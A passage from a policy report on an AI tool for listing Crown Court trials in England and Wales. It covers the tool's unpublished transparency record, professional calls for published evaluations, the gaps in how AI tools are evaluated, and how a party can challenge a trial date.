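### The missing transparency record

The government's guidance on transparency records, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides each record into two tiers. The first is for the general public and contains the tool's name, a web address, a contact email and a short description. The description should explain what the tool does, roughly how it works, why the organisation introduced it and how it fits into the wider decision.

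The second tier gives journalists, campaigners and other specialists more detail. It names the organisation and team responsible, any outside supplier and that supplier's role. It also gives the job title of the senior responsible owner, who should ideally be accountable for how staff use the tool as well as for building it. The record describes technical matters in general terms, to avoid exposing trade secrets or security weaknesses.

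Even the basic fields for the listing tool would provide details that ministers have not given, including whether an outside company built it. They would also show which official is accountable if the tool makes the same error at many courts.

The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including people's procedural rights. It does not cover software that only sends internal diary invitations. The Ministry of Justice marks some projects in the Explorer as needing no record, but it marked the listing tool "Pending" in September, so it evidently accepts that the standard covers the tool. The ministry does not appear to have published the record by early December 2026.

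The record may be late, depending on which part of the guidance applies. Under one passage, organisations should publish when they are piloting or deploying a tool. The next passage limits publication to tools "in the production phase", and the ministry could argue that a pilot in two courts has not reached that phase. Writing a record takes about three to five hours once the information is available, so the delay probably comes from gathering facts or getting approval.

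Leaving some details out of the record may be justified. A lawyer who knew exactly how the tool calculated a trial's length might name an unnecessary expert witness to push a case over the five-day limit and into a higher tier. The guidance allows organisations to withhold details that would help people manipulate a system, but recommends a record with some gaps over no record.

### What the professions want and what evaluations measure

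The Law Society wants the results of AI pilots published. In June 2026, Lammy announced more AI for the Crown Court, including the tool for finding trial-ready cases. The society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the plan but called for a thorough evaluation, publication of its findings and of AI's impact on the justice system, and "robust safeguards", the Law Society Gazette reported. Jeffery added that technology "cannot replace vital funding and additional court staff".

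The demand for publication goes further than anything ministers have promised. In March, Sackman expected to publish something only if HMCTS decided to take the listing tool beyond the pilot. The pilot could therefore fail without a public explanation, although other courts and governments would benefit from knowing why.

The Bar Council and the Criminal Bar Association, which represent barristers, do not appear to have taken a public position on the tool. In comments on the backlog earlier in the year, Andrew Thomas KC, the association's vice-chair, singled out one measure, the removal of the cap on sitting days.

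Sargeant's July 2026 review supports the call for better evaluation. She identified 45 AI tools in use or development in civil, family and administrative justice. Only seven had any public evaluation data, according to *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026). Sargeant found that evaluations mostly measured efficiency and how well a tool did its task, often using staff's own estimates of time saved. No study in her review examined the effects on people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system.

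Her review did not cover criminal courts, but she expects its findings to apply there too. The listing pilot seems to fit the pattern. Sackman's criteria include administrative effort, courtroom use and the confidence of judges and staff, but she did not mention asking victims, witnesses or defendants about their experience.

A court could do well on those criteria while making life worse for witnesses. Suppose the tool helps staff fill more gaps by moving trials at short notice. Courtrooms would be busier and staff might be pleased, but a witness who used to get one new date might now get three. To detect this, HMCTS would have to record how often each trial's date changes and how much notice people receive. It should also compare waiting times for child witnesses and other vulnerable people before and after it introduces the tool.

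Sargeant accepts that a faster system itself improves access to justice. For someone with a trial date in 2029, an earlier date may matter more than anything else the court could offer. But she also reports evidence that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may make the process seem less fair and dignified. The effect may well be weaker for scheduling than for decisions about the case itself, but nobody has tested this.

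### How to challenge a trial date

A defendant or prosecutor can already challenge a trial date, whether or not the listing tool influenced it, but there is no separate procedure for challenging the tool's forecast. Under its contestability principle, HMCTS promises "proportionate and accessible processes" for contesting an AI system's outputs, but it does not seem to have published any for listing. HMCTS's April summary of its AI plans (HMCTS, 2026) omits contestability from the principles, perhaps only to save space.

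The ordinary routes are in the Practice Direction from the Judiciary of England and Wales.

| Problem | What the prosecution or defence can do |
|---|---|
| New facts affect the case's priority or length | Tell the court, which can revise the tier and review the estimate |
| The trial is on the Advance List but may not be ready | Send information to the Case Progression Meeting |
| The Firm List or Daily List causes a difficulty | Object promptly, using the method in the Court Listing Plan |
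| The date is unsuitable | Agree a new one with the other side and the listing officer, where the Resident Judge allows this, or apply to a judge |
| A Fixed Date is at risk | Ask the court to hold a hearing to review it |
| The court ran out of time for the trial | Argue for higher priority or a Fixed Date at the hearing that must follow |

A party who asks a judge to change a date must show a good reason. The lawyers have to explain how the change would affect the defendant and witnesses, and know when everyone is available. A barrister's absence is not normally a good enough reason if another barrister can fairly take over.

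In the burglary case, suppose the judge accepts a forecast of four days and the defence expects the trial to take six. The defence can show that the shop worker needs an interpreter and that two experts will disagree about the fingerprints, without having to prove that the software is faulty. One advantage of leaving the decision with a judge is that a lawyer can win the argument without understanding how the model works.

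The defence may not know that the tool made a forecast. The listing rules do not require a court to disclose one, so a lawyer who suspects that the tool played a part would have to ask. Courts could solve this by giving both sides the forecast at the plea hearing, alongside the lawyers' own estimates.

Lawyers may also have to wait for a court to publish its Court Listing Plan, which should set out whom to contact and how to send information to the weekly meeting. Until then, they may have to rely on the listing office.

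Witnesses and victims have a weaker position because they are not parties to the case. The Case Progression Meeting must consider information from "other interested parties", which might include them. If it does not, the 12-year-old in the earlier example depends on the prosecutor or the Witness Care Unit to explain the effect of another delay.

These routes can correct one date at a time, but they are poorly suited to finding a fault that affects many cases. A solicitor whose client's trial overran cannot tell from that case whether the tool underestimates trials with interpreters across all courts. Finding such a fault would require HMCTS to publish its error figures, or lawyers to pool their experience across many courts.

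Once a judge has decided, there are few ways to challenge the decision before the trial. The Senior Courts Act 1981 does not let the High Court review the Crown Court's decisions in matters relating to trial on indictment (trial by jury). This restriction probably covers most decisions about trial dates. A convicted defendant can still argue on appeal that delay made the trial unfair, but by then any witnesses will already have had to wait.
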